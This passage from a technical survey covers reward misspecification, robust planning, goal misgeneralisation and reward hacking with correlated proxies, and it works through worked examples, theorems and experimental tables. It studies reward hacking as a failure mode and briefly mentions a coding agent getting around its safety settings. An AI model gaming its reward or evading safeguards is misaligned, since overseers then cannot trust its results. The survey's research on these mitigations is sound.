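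They doubt that this helps much. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome. But how much it helps depends heavily on how attainability varies within a group. Suppose a group has a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to about 4. The designer could name one safe group with about 7 bits, and the agent could reach it 63% of the time, which meets the threshold of 0.5.

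Real preferences probably lie between these extremes. The important quantity is the number of separate things the designer has to specify. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) measures this for systems that choose between answers. Its "alignment dimension" is the largest number of pairs of answers for which the plausible rewards allow every combination of preferences. If this number is infinite, no learning method can succeed in general, because feedback on some pairs does not settle the right choice on others.

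The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. This assumption can fail because people design circuit breakers, locks and approval procedures to put bad outcomes out of reach. Where these work, the attainable outcomes are better than average and the theorem doesn't apply. A sufficiently capable agent might get around such safeguards, as the coding agent does with its safety settings.

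### Optimising less

The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum. Marklund and colleagues prove that weaker optimisation can do better than both perfect optimisation and none, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent incurs a KL penalty for leaving its reference policy, here an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The optimisation pressure κ is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. If some policies in the mixture are sometimes better than others, then however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some κ above zero give an expected value above V₀.

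Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 policies that look equally good beforehand. Their true returns are 1 for 500 policies, 0 for 499 and −1 for the last. The proxy scores every policy correctly except the worst, which it scores at 2. The expected true return is 0.50 with no optimisation and rises to 0.88 at optimisation strength κ = 3. It then falls to 0.11 at κ = 6 and −0.96 at κ = 10, as the agent increasingly favours the worst policy because it has the highest proxy score.

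In the proof, the proxy is a weak signal of the true reward plus random noise. Optimising the proxy a little favours good policies slightly, since the noise is as likely to raise one policy's score as another's. The gain can be tiny if the proxy carries little information, and the designer can't determine from the theorem which κ to use. Limiting optimisation also gives up some of the value that a very capable system could provide.

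Current AI systems may not fit the assumption of a perfect optimiser. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which no longer explicitly maximises a reward once people are using it. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when such systems are safe. Their theorem also does not cover rewards based directly on actions, such as rewards for imitating people.

### Learning what people want along the way

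The million entries in the toy case are necessary only because the designer must finish the reward before anyone knows the environment. If the agent can ask questions after seeing which outcomes are attainable, the designer no longer needs a plan for every label. The agent could describe attainable outcomes one at a time and ask whether each is safe. If one outcome in 100 is safe, it would need 100 questions on average. Regan and Boutilier's method, which stops asking once the remaining uncertainty can cause only a little regret, might need fewer.

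Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and that the agent could learn what people want from its environment. Van Roy imagines the genie in the story of King Midas asking whether the king wants even his food to turn to gold. Such learning could avoid severe mistakes, but Van Roy says we still need methods that can do it at scale.

The agent also has to ask about the right things. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is unreliable in a fraction α of situations. Two possible true rewards differ only in those situations, so the agent needs many questions to tell them apart, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. If α is one in a million, an agent picking situations at random would find an unreliable one about once in a million tries. The agent avoids this problem if it knows where feedback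 is unreliable and can ask about those situations. A designer who never thought of lava cannot provide that knowledge in advance, so the agent would have to recognise for itself that lava is worth asking about.

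## Uncertainty about the environment: robust planning and training

Alice's robot drove through lava because her reward left lava out. But a specification can be incomplete even when the reward is right. The designer may not know how the world responds to the system's actions, or may train the system only in situations where a wrong goal works as well as the intended one. Max regret is then the maximum over every environment that might be the real one, instead of over every plausible objective.

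### Planning with uncertain transitions

A robust Markov decision process replaces the transition probabilities with a set 𝒫 of possible transition models. The set usually comes from data. It might contain every model within a certain distance of an estimate, for example. The standard aim is the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P)$$

Here R(π, P) is the return of policy π under model P. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the chosen policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value with at least 95% probability.

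Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. Much of the later work builds on two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which rely on a property called rectangularity. A set of models is rectangular if an imagined adversary can choose the transitions for each state and action without restricting its choices anywhere else. (A weaker version requires independence only between states.) If 𝒫(s, a) contains the possible distributions over the next state, the best worst-case value v satisfies

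$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \Big]$$

A computer can solve this equation by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

For example, suppose a robot can reach its destination through a back corridor, which takes 3 or 6 minutes, or through a hall. From the hall, it can take a ramp, which always takes 5 minutes, or a lift, which takes 1 or 9. The two uncertain times are independent, and the robot has to choose its route without knowing them. To minimize its worst-case time, it can plan backwards. In the hall, it would choose the ramp, because the lift could take 9 minutes. The hall's worst case is therefore 5 minutes, so at the entrance the robot would choose the hall over the corridor, which could take 6. Planning backwards works here because a slow lift is worse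 for the robot than a fast one, however long the corridor takes.

Grand-Clément proves that this kind of planning gives the right answer for every reward, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set, together with all averages of its members, is rectangular between states. For sets without this structure, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

### Why worst-case plans are cautious

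Rectangularity makes planning easier, but it also allows the worst case to happen everywhere at once. Suppose a route through three corridors takes 6 minutes, and a cleaner is blocking one of the corridors, which adds 10 minutes. The true worst case is 16 minutes. A rectangular model allows all three corridors to be blocked, so its worst case is 36 minutes, and a robot that relies on it prefers a 20-minute detour.

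Worst-case value can be a poor guide even when the set of models is accurate. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case value does not distinguish a bad policy from an environment in which every policy does badly.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows the difference. A robot repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 with probability p, the other with probability 1 − p, and nobody knows p. With γ = 0.9, no policy can return more than 2.37 if p is one half, because the doors are then equally good. A robot that chooses by coin toss every time gets 2.37 whatever p is.

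Another robot tosses a coin only once. If it finds the reward, it uses that door forever, and otherwise it always uses the other one. It earns 4.29 if p is 0 or 1, but its worst-case value is also 2.37, so the two robots tie on worst-case value. Their max regret differs: it is 2.37 for the robot that keeps tossing coins and 0.73 for the one that tosses once.

### Why regret does not decompose

Regret is harder to plan for because the same transition model must apply to the policy and to whatever it is compared with. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which a company wants to improve on a known baseline policy. Under the usual test, a new policy passes if its lowest possible return is at least the baseline's highest. This can assume a slow lift for the new policy and a fast lift for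 the baseline, so the baseline can fail even when compared with itself.

Petrik and colleagues use the same model for both policies, so a slow lift hurts the baseline too. Whether it makes the new policy look worse by comparison depends on how much each policy uses the lift, which depends on transitions elsewhere. The adversary therefore can't choose transitions state by state, and the problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. It becomes tractable if the designer knows exactly what happens under the baseline, because the baseline's return is then a fixed number. Their practical algorithm assumes this knowledge even when the designer lacks it.

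As with uncertain rewards, the best policy may have to randomise. In their example, only a randomised policy guarantees any improvement on the baseline.

Full regret compares the policy with the best policy for each model. Engelen and colleagues prove that minimising its maximum over the models is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, even when the uncertainty is independent across states and actions. An efficient exact method is therefore very unlikely to exist.

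Checking only the extreme models can miss the worst case. A fixed policy's regret is highest at a corner of the plausible set when rewards are uncertain, but the worst model can lie in the interior when transitions are uncertain. In one example, the difference in return between two policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. The difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and peaks at about 0.072 near x = 0.54.

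### Adding up regret step by step

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, nevertheless find a useful way to break regret into steps. They work with costs instead of rewards. Let V\*(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. The regret of a policy from s is then

$$\mathrm{reg}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[\mathrm{gap}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\mathrm{reg}(s')\Big]$$

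$$\mathrm{gap}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The gap is what the robot loses by taking action a now and acting perfectly afterwards. Under a single model, these losses add up to exactly the policy's regret. With several possible models, the method assumes the worst one at every step and picks the action with the lowest total.

Rigter and colleagues state that this minimises max regret exactly when the uncertainties are independent. The robot in the hall is a counterexample:

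| Route | Longest time | True max regret | Step-by-step total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, then ramp | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Hall, then lift | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Back corridor | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The ramp has the lowest maximum regret, 4 minutes, which occurs if the lift is fast. But the step-by-step method adds 2 minutes for entering the hall, because the corridor would have been 2 minutes quicker if the lift were slow and the corridor clear. The total of 6 minutes assumes that the lift is slow when the robot enters the hall and fast when it reaches the ramp. Because of this inflated total, the method selects the corridor. The proof is correct that an adversary can combine costs and transitions from different models, but it doesn't account for V\*, which is also part of each gap and depends on the whole model.

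The total is never too low, so it is still a valid upper limit on regret over the models considered. Rigter and colleagues also give a way to tighten this limit, designed for dependent uncertainties. The robot plans in blocks of n steps, and the adversary must keep to one model within each block. With two-step blocks, the ramp's total falls to 4 and the robot chooses the ramp. Multiplying the block length by a whole number never raises the best achievable limit, but the computation for each block can grow very quickly.

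They tested the method in three domains with dependent uncertainties, each represented by a finite sample of models:

- In a medical problem, a doctor chooses among three treatments each day for a patient whose response to them is unknown.
- In a rescue problem, a robot crosses a grid in which it knows only roughly where the swamps and obstacles are.
- In an ocean problem, an underwater glider must cope with any of 12 hourly forecasts of currents in the Norwegian Sea.

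For each problem they divided a method's max regret by that of the worst method. The averages over 250 medical problems were:

| Steps per block | Relative max regret | Average time | Relative max regret on 100 new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 | 5 seconds | 0.674 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 21 seconds | 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 78 seconds | 0.625 |

An earlier approximation, which compares each action only with the alternative that has the lowest immediate cost, scored about 0.9. On the new models, however, another method did best, scoring 0.574 in under 5 seconds. The guarantee covers only the sampled models, so the choice of sample matters as well as the planning.

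In the other two domains, an exact search for the best deterministic policy without memory also did well but was slow. Longer blocks did better because the robot's choices within a block can depend on how many steps have passed.

Engelen and colleagues reduce regret by preparing several policies and choosing among them after deployment. Suppose a motor slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and its chance of failure is the squared error of its calibration. The best single calibration is 1/2, with a maximum regret of 1/4. If the system has three calibrations, at 0, 1/2 and 1, and always uses the best one, the maximum regret is 1/16.

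In a simulated data centre, where returns could reach 2,080, using two policies instead of one cut the largest regret found from 14.3 to 3.9, and using ten cut it to 0.8. These figures come from 1,000 sampled environments and do not account for the search for the right policy. After 10,000 trials with ten policies, only about half the runs had identified the best one, although the recommended policies were almost as good.

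### When training does not separate two goals

A designer who trains a system by trial and error doesn't need a list of transition models, but does have to choose the training situations, which are also part of the specification. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained system stays capable in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing an unintended goal. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. demonstrated this in 2022.

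In an example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for cheese, but it does much worse when the cheese is elsewhere.

Each maze layout is a "level". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. Suppose a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Assume also that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best expected return.

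The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, training could find a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there. This is because a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. For example, if 1% of training mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% in training but could lose everything in deployment.

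This specification fails the adequacy criterion even though its reward is the intended objective. The theorem shows that training could find such a policy, but not how likely this is.

The second theorem concerns policies whose largest expected regret over all levels is within ε of the minimum possible. Any such policy falls at most ε short of the best true return in deployment, whatever mixture of those levels it meets there. Because a policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so on average over any mixture of them.

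This is much better than the situation of the robot near the vase, which cannot see which objective is true and so has to accept a max regret of 12/7. If the mouse cannot see the whole maze, the guarantee weakens by the smallest max regret that any single policy can achieve. It also weakens if the adversary only comes close to finding the worst levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising worst-case value can still lead to goal misgeneralisation when some levels allow only a low return. If one maze has no path to the cheese, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, including one that always runs to the corner. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so worst-case regret still depends on how the policy performs in the other mazes.

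### Training on the levels with the most regret

Dennis and colleagues introduced regret-based environment design in 2020. An adversary picks levels in which the current policy has high regret, the policy trains on those levels, and the process repeats. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks more of those mazes.

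Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two versions of this with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. One version draws random levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. The other also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The practical method subtracts the policy's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. The other uses an algorithm that solves the maze exactly, which is possible only in simple environments.

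They used three kinds of maze and tested the trained mice on distinguishing levels:

- With the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.
- With the cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%, and regret-based methods could cope with less.
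- In the third kind, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so a mouse can learn to value keys for their own sake. Ordinary training again needed about 10%.

The best combination, editing levels and solving them exactly, was robust in all three at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. The other regret-based methods each failed below some threshold, although the theorem has no such threshold. An adversary can only keep levels it has found, and the edits in the main experiments never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, the method could prevent goal misgeneralisation even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

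Poor estimates of regret caused a different failure in the keys and chests mazes, where editing levels using the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom achieves a high return there by chance. The best return it has achieved is far below the best possible one, so the estimated regret is too low for the adversary to select those levels.

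Estimating regret remains a problem, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is devoted to it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy. It instead picks levels by "learnability", favouring those that the agent solves sometimes but not always. This could work badly against goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always runs to the corner would almost never solve mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes would get learnability scores about as low as impossible ones.

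Even with perfect estimates, the second theorem applies only if the reward is correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in exactly such cases, as Alice's was for lava. If the mouse is mistakenly rewarded for reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, running to the corner has no measured regret, and the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing those mazes. If the mouse is rewarded for something harmful that is possible only in rare levels, the adversary will choose those levels and train the mouse to do it.

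They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in the rare levels. The adversary would then choose a plausible reward as well as a level, but the mouse would see only the level. If the reward might be for the cheese or for the corner, and the mouse has time to reach only one of them, the best it can do is choose at random. Its max regret is then 1/2, and more training in those mazes can't lower it.

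## Proxies known only to correlate with the true reward

A designer who can't list the plausible rewards may still know that the proxy works well enough for ordinary behaviour. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But if self-driving cars raise the average speed by blocking a ramp, it is no longer a good guide to commute times. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan base a definition of reward hacking on this pattern in *Correlated Proxies*.

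This definition of reward hacking depends on a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Let f₀ be the reference policy's visitation frequencies, scaled to add up to 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the proxy r̂ and the true reward r over states and actions drawn from f₀. If ρ is above zero, r̂ is a correlated proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. A proxy is hackable if this is true of any of its optimal policies. Hackability resembles failing the adequacy criterion at zero tolerance, except that the standard is the reference policy's true return instead of the best achievable one.

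A high correlation does not rule out hacking. For the chatbot whose proxy overrates only harmful answers in a rare style, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9975 under the reference policy, but maximising the proxy lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.

### A penalty on where the policy goes

The correlation says little about behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the trained policy for going to different places. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of visitation frequencies:

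$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{f(s,a)^2}{f_0(s,a)} - 1$$

Let G be the policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under f₀. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward, also under f₀. If the policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

$$r \cdot f - r \cdot f_0 \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{\rho}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

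Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising the proxy return minus a penalty, and the penalty shrinks as ρ approaches 1.

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two approaches coincide, but over many steps small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that none of a broad class of penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement on the reference policy. In their counterexample, the reference policy leaves a good state for a bad one with a small probability at each step, and a new policy doubles that probability. With γ = 0.99, the probability rises from 1% to 2%, a KL divergence of only about 0.004 in the good state, but the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third.

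They compared penalties in five environments, including the traffic, pandemic, insulin and garden problems familiar from reward repair. The pandemic proxy ignores political costs, and the insulin proxy counts the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. In the garden, a robot gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered. In the chatbot environment, a small reward model serves as the proxy for a larger one. The table shows median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

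| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

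Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. The penalty on visits beat the reference policy in every case. However, these figures use the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward for each method, and a designer could not choose the weight that way in practice.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng model the same problem as a game. Their plausible set contains every reward with mean M, standard deviation V and correlation ρ with the proxy, all measured under f₀. They seek the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set.

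Let ẑ be the proxy after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every reward in the set then has the form

$$r = M + V\left(\rho\,\hat z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;u\right)$$

where u has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with ẑ under f₀. The adversary can choose only u. Let w = f/f₀ be how many times as often the policy visits each state and action as the reference policy does. The adversary's best choice is

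$$u^* = -\,\frac{w - 1 - G\hat z}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}}$$

This lowers the reward wherever the policy goes more often than its gain on the proxy can explain. Substituting it back gives the lowest possible improvement on the reference policy:

$$\min_{r}\,\left(r \cdot f - r \cdot f_0\right) = V\left(\rho\, G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximise this quantity. If the true reward is in the set, the true return improves by at least this much.

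Because this is the exact minimum, it is never below the earlier bound. For a chatbot that always refuses, it guarantees an improvement of 0.81 standard deviations, against 0.76 from the earlier bound. But the two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, those for which

$$G > \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The proxy gain G can never exceed √χ². To have a positive bound, a policy therefore needs at least 44% of the largest proxy gain possible for its divergence when ρ = 0.9, and 95% when ρ = 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every ρ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

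### A loss measured from the reference policy

Every reward in the set gives the reference policy the same return, M. Maximising worst-case value is therefore the same as minimising the largest loss relative to the reference policy, and the usual objection that worst-case value depends on arbitrary zero points no longer applies. Fixing V also gives the objectives a common unit, although that unit depends on how the reference policy behaves.

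The guarantee is still weaker than a bound on regret, because copying a poor reference policy counts as no loss. Laidlaw and colleagues can bound regret only by subtracting the guaranteed improvement from the reference policy's regret. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty on visits raised the true reward by about 1.1, but training on the true reward raised it by 9.6.

Switching to minimax regret over the same set would not necessarily help. With only three answers, u can point in only two directions, so the chatbot's plausible set has two members. One is the true reward, and the other gives refusals and plain harmful answers almost the same rewards as before but values the rare style at about 2.2. The max-min policy refuses 99.8% of the time, but the minimax regret policy uses the rare style about 55% of the time because refusing would lose 1.2 under the second objective. If the designer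 knows that no answer is worth more than 1, the second objective is ruled out and both policies always refuse.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies in the same five environments and compared them with the original chi-squared penalty on visits. They tried values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 and aimed to pick the one with the best worst-case return. Scores in the table are in units of each reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, which itself scores 0. The worst-case figures exclude behaviour the reference policy never shows.

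| Environment (ρ) | Method | True reward | Proxy reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | Penalty | 16.91 | 3.41 | −19,600 |
| | Max-min | 12.70 | 3.63 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | Penalty | −1.04 | 1.75 | −5,310,000 |
| | Max-min | 1.25 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Insulin (0.9) | Penalty | 6,000 | 100 | −27.5 |
| | Max-min | 6,300 | 103 | −1.7 |
| Garden (0.4) | Penalty | 6.28 | 6.83 | −1.51 |
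| | Max-min | 4.56 | 4.68 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot (0.4) | Penalty | 8.30 | 0.63 | −1.84 |
| | Max-min | 5.38 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every environment. It also raised true reward in the pandemic and insulin environments, but lowered it by about a quarter in the traffic and garden environments and by a third for the chatbot.

Every worst-case figure in the table is below 0, the score that copying the reference policy would have earned. The theorem therefore does not certify any of these policies as an improvement on the reference policy, and the max-min policies were not the true optimum of their own objective. Most of them did beat the reference policy on the true reward, but that result covers only five particular true rewards and does not guarantee improvement on others.

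### Choosing the correlation

Nobody knows ρ exactly. In theory, underestimating it is safe, because any policy that passes the test for improvement at one value of ρ also passes at every higher value. But overestimating it leaves too little protection.

In practice, policies trained with low values of ρ often did badly too. Max-min policies had a lower true reward than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 combinations of environment and ρ for which Liu and colleagues report full results. In the traffic environment, they beat the reference policy only when ρ was 0.3 or 0.4. With exact optimisation, the policy for ρ = 0.1 should have done at least as well as the reference policy, unless the true correlation was below 0.1. It more likely fell short because of errors in optimisation or in estimating how often each policy visits each state.

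Picking ρ by its worst-case return can also lead to a lower true reward. For insulin, this rule selects ρ = 0.9, which gives a true reward of −48,200 before rescaling, while 0.8 would have given −33,300.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from a sample of behaviour for which someone supplies the true reward. With 200 independent examples and a measured correlation of 0.4, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.51, and a cautious designer could use the lower end. But a sample can easily miss rare failures. A sample of 200 of the chatbot's answers has an 82% chance of including none in the rare style. If it includes none, the measured correlation is exactly 1, the penalty disappears and the trained chatbot always uses the rare style.

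Their other suggestion is to minimise regret over the possible values of ρ. For each value, regret would be the best achievable worst-case return minus the policy's own worst-case return. This would protect against a bad guess of ρ, but it would not bound regret under the true reward because it still compares worst-case returns.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

The correlation places no limit on the true reward for states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low, so a policy that goes there even once in a million steps has no guarantee. This also means that no improvement can be guaranteed if it depends on doing something new.

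Avoiding such states requires a good estimate of w. In large environments, both methods train a neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and compute w from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the original code for the penalty barely trained this network. In traffic, its loss stayed near 1.4, about what random guessing would give. With more training, the share of time the penalised policy spent in unfamiliar states fell from 0.038% to 0.018%, and the max-min policy spent none that the network could detect. The network found no unfamiliar behaviour in the pandemic and insulin environments, but it may have missed rare cases.

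The garden is small enough to count visits directly. The max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time in unfamiliar territory, compared with 0.003% for the penalised policy with the better-trained network. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of greater robustness. But on familiar behaviour, the penalised policy had the better worst case, −1.09 compared with −1.37. The max-min policy is better overall only if the lowest possible reward is below about −13,500 standard deviations.

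### Restricting the adversary to known features

Liu and colleagues worry that such a broad plausible set makes policies too cautious and includes rewards nobody would hold. They therefore assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can then change only the weights, and a designer can inspect the weights it chooses to see where the proxy is vulnerable.

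The table shows the worst case over weighted sums, first of the proxy's features and then of the true reward's. The true traffic reward uses commute time instead of speed, and the true pandemic reward adds political cost.

| Environment | Training | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| | Max-min with known features | 0.20 | −0.12 |
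| Pandemic | Max-min | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| | Max-min with known features | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The restricted method guarantees an improvement on the reference policy in both environments with the right features, but in neither with the true reward's features. In traffic, the restricted policy then does worse than the unrestricted one. The restriction still raised the actual true reward from 12.70 to 16.46 in traffic and from 1.25 to 3.65 in the pandemic simulation. But the guarantee depends on the designer listing everything that matters, as it did when Regan and Boutilier elicited a reward with 12 parameters.

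### What an ordinary penalty certifies

Penalties can provide robustness even if nobody designed them for a particular plausible set. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that common penalties on a policy are equivalent to planning for the worst reward in a set. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), by Brekelmans and colleagues, works out which changes an adversary can make to the reward, depending on the type of penalty, its strength and the reference policy. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) starts with a given set of uncertainties and builds a penalty from it, which reduces the computation needed for robust learning.

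These results mostly assume that the adversary can change the reward in each state independently. A fixed correlation makes the changes in different states depend on each other, so Liu and colleagues had to solve their game directly.

The KL penalty shows how the equivalence works. In a one-step problem with reference policy π₀ and penalty weight λ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\lambda} \mathbb{E}_\pi[r], \qquad \mathcal{R}_\lambda = \left\{\, r : \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{(\hat r - r)/\lambda}\right] \le 1 \,\right\}$$

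The penalised score is therefore the policy's worst-case value over a particular set of rewards. This set includes rewards that the proxy greatly overestimates on answers the reference policy rarely gives, by up to roughly λ log(1/p), where p is the answer's probability under the reference policy. For larger overestimates, the guarantee weakens quickly.

For the chatbot's rare style, this limit is about 6.9λ, and the proxy overrates the style by 1.1. With λ = 1, the true reward is just outside the set, and adding 0.002 to every answer's reward would bring it in. The trained chatbot's true return is therefore guaranteed to be at least 0.71, and it is actually 0.80. With λ = 0.1, the required addition rises to 0.41 and the guarantee drops to 0.54, below the reference policy's 0.6. The trained chatbot's actual return is still above 0.99, so a penalty can work much better than its guarantee suggests.

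*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows that the best penalised policy is also optimal for the adversary's chosen reward when the penalty is removed. This does not guarantee that the policy is close to optimal for the intended reward. For the chatbot with λ = 1, the adversary's reward is 0.71 for all three answers, so every policy is optimal for it.

A KL penalty does not guarantee an improvement on the reference policy either, because that policy's return can vary across the rewards in the penalty's set. With λ = 1, the set includes a reward that assigns 1 to refusals, 10 to plain harmful answers and 0 to the rare style. Under that reward, the reference policy returns about 4.6 and the trained chatbot 2.8. The penalty guarantees a minimum return under every objective in its set, but it does not show how much better another policy could do or whether the set contains the intended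 objective.

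## Worst-case regret and worst-case value in language-model training

Training a chatbot for worst-case value maximises its lowest return over a set of plausible rewards, without accounting for how much better another policy could do. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead trained a small language model to keep its worst-case regret low. They aimed to prevent reward over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward after the answers start getting worse. They also compared the model with one trained for worst-case value, an unusually direct test of how conservative each criterion is.

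### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true reward, and it is expensive to have people rate every answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

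$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to N = 60,000. In their experiments a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

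More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 38%. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. These tests selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

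### Combining several reward models

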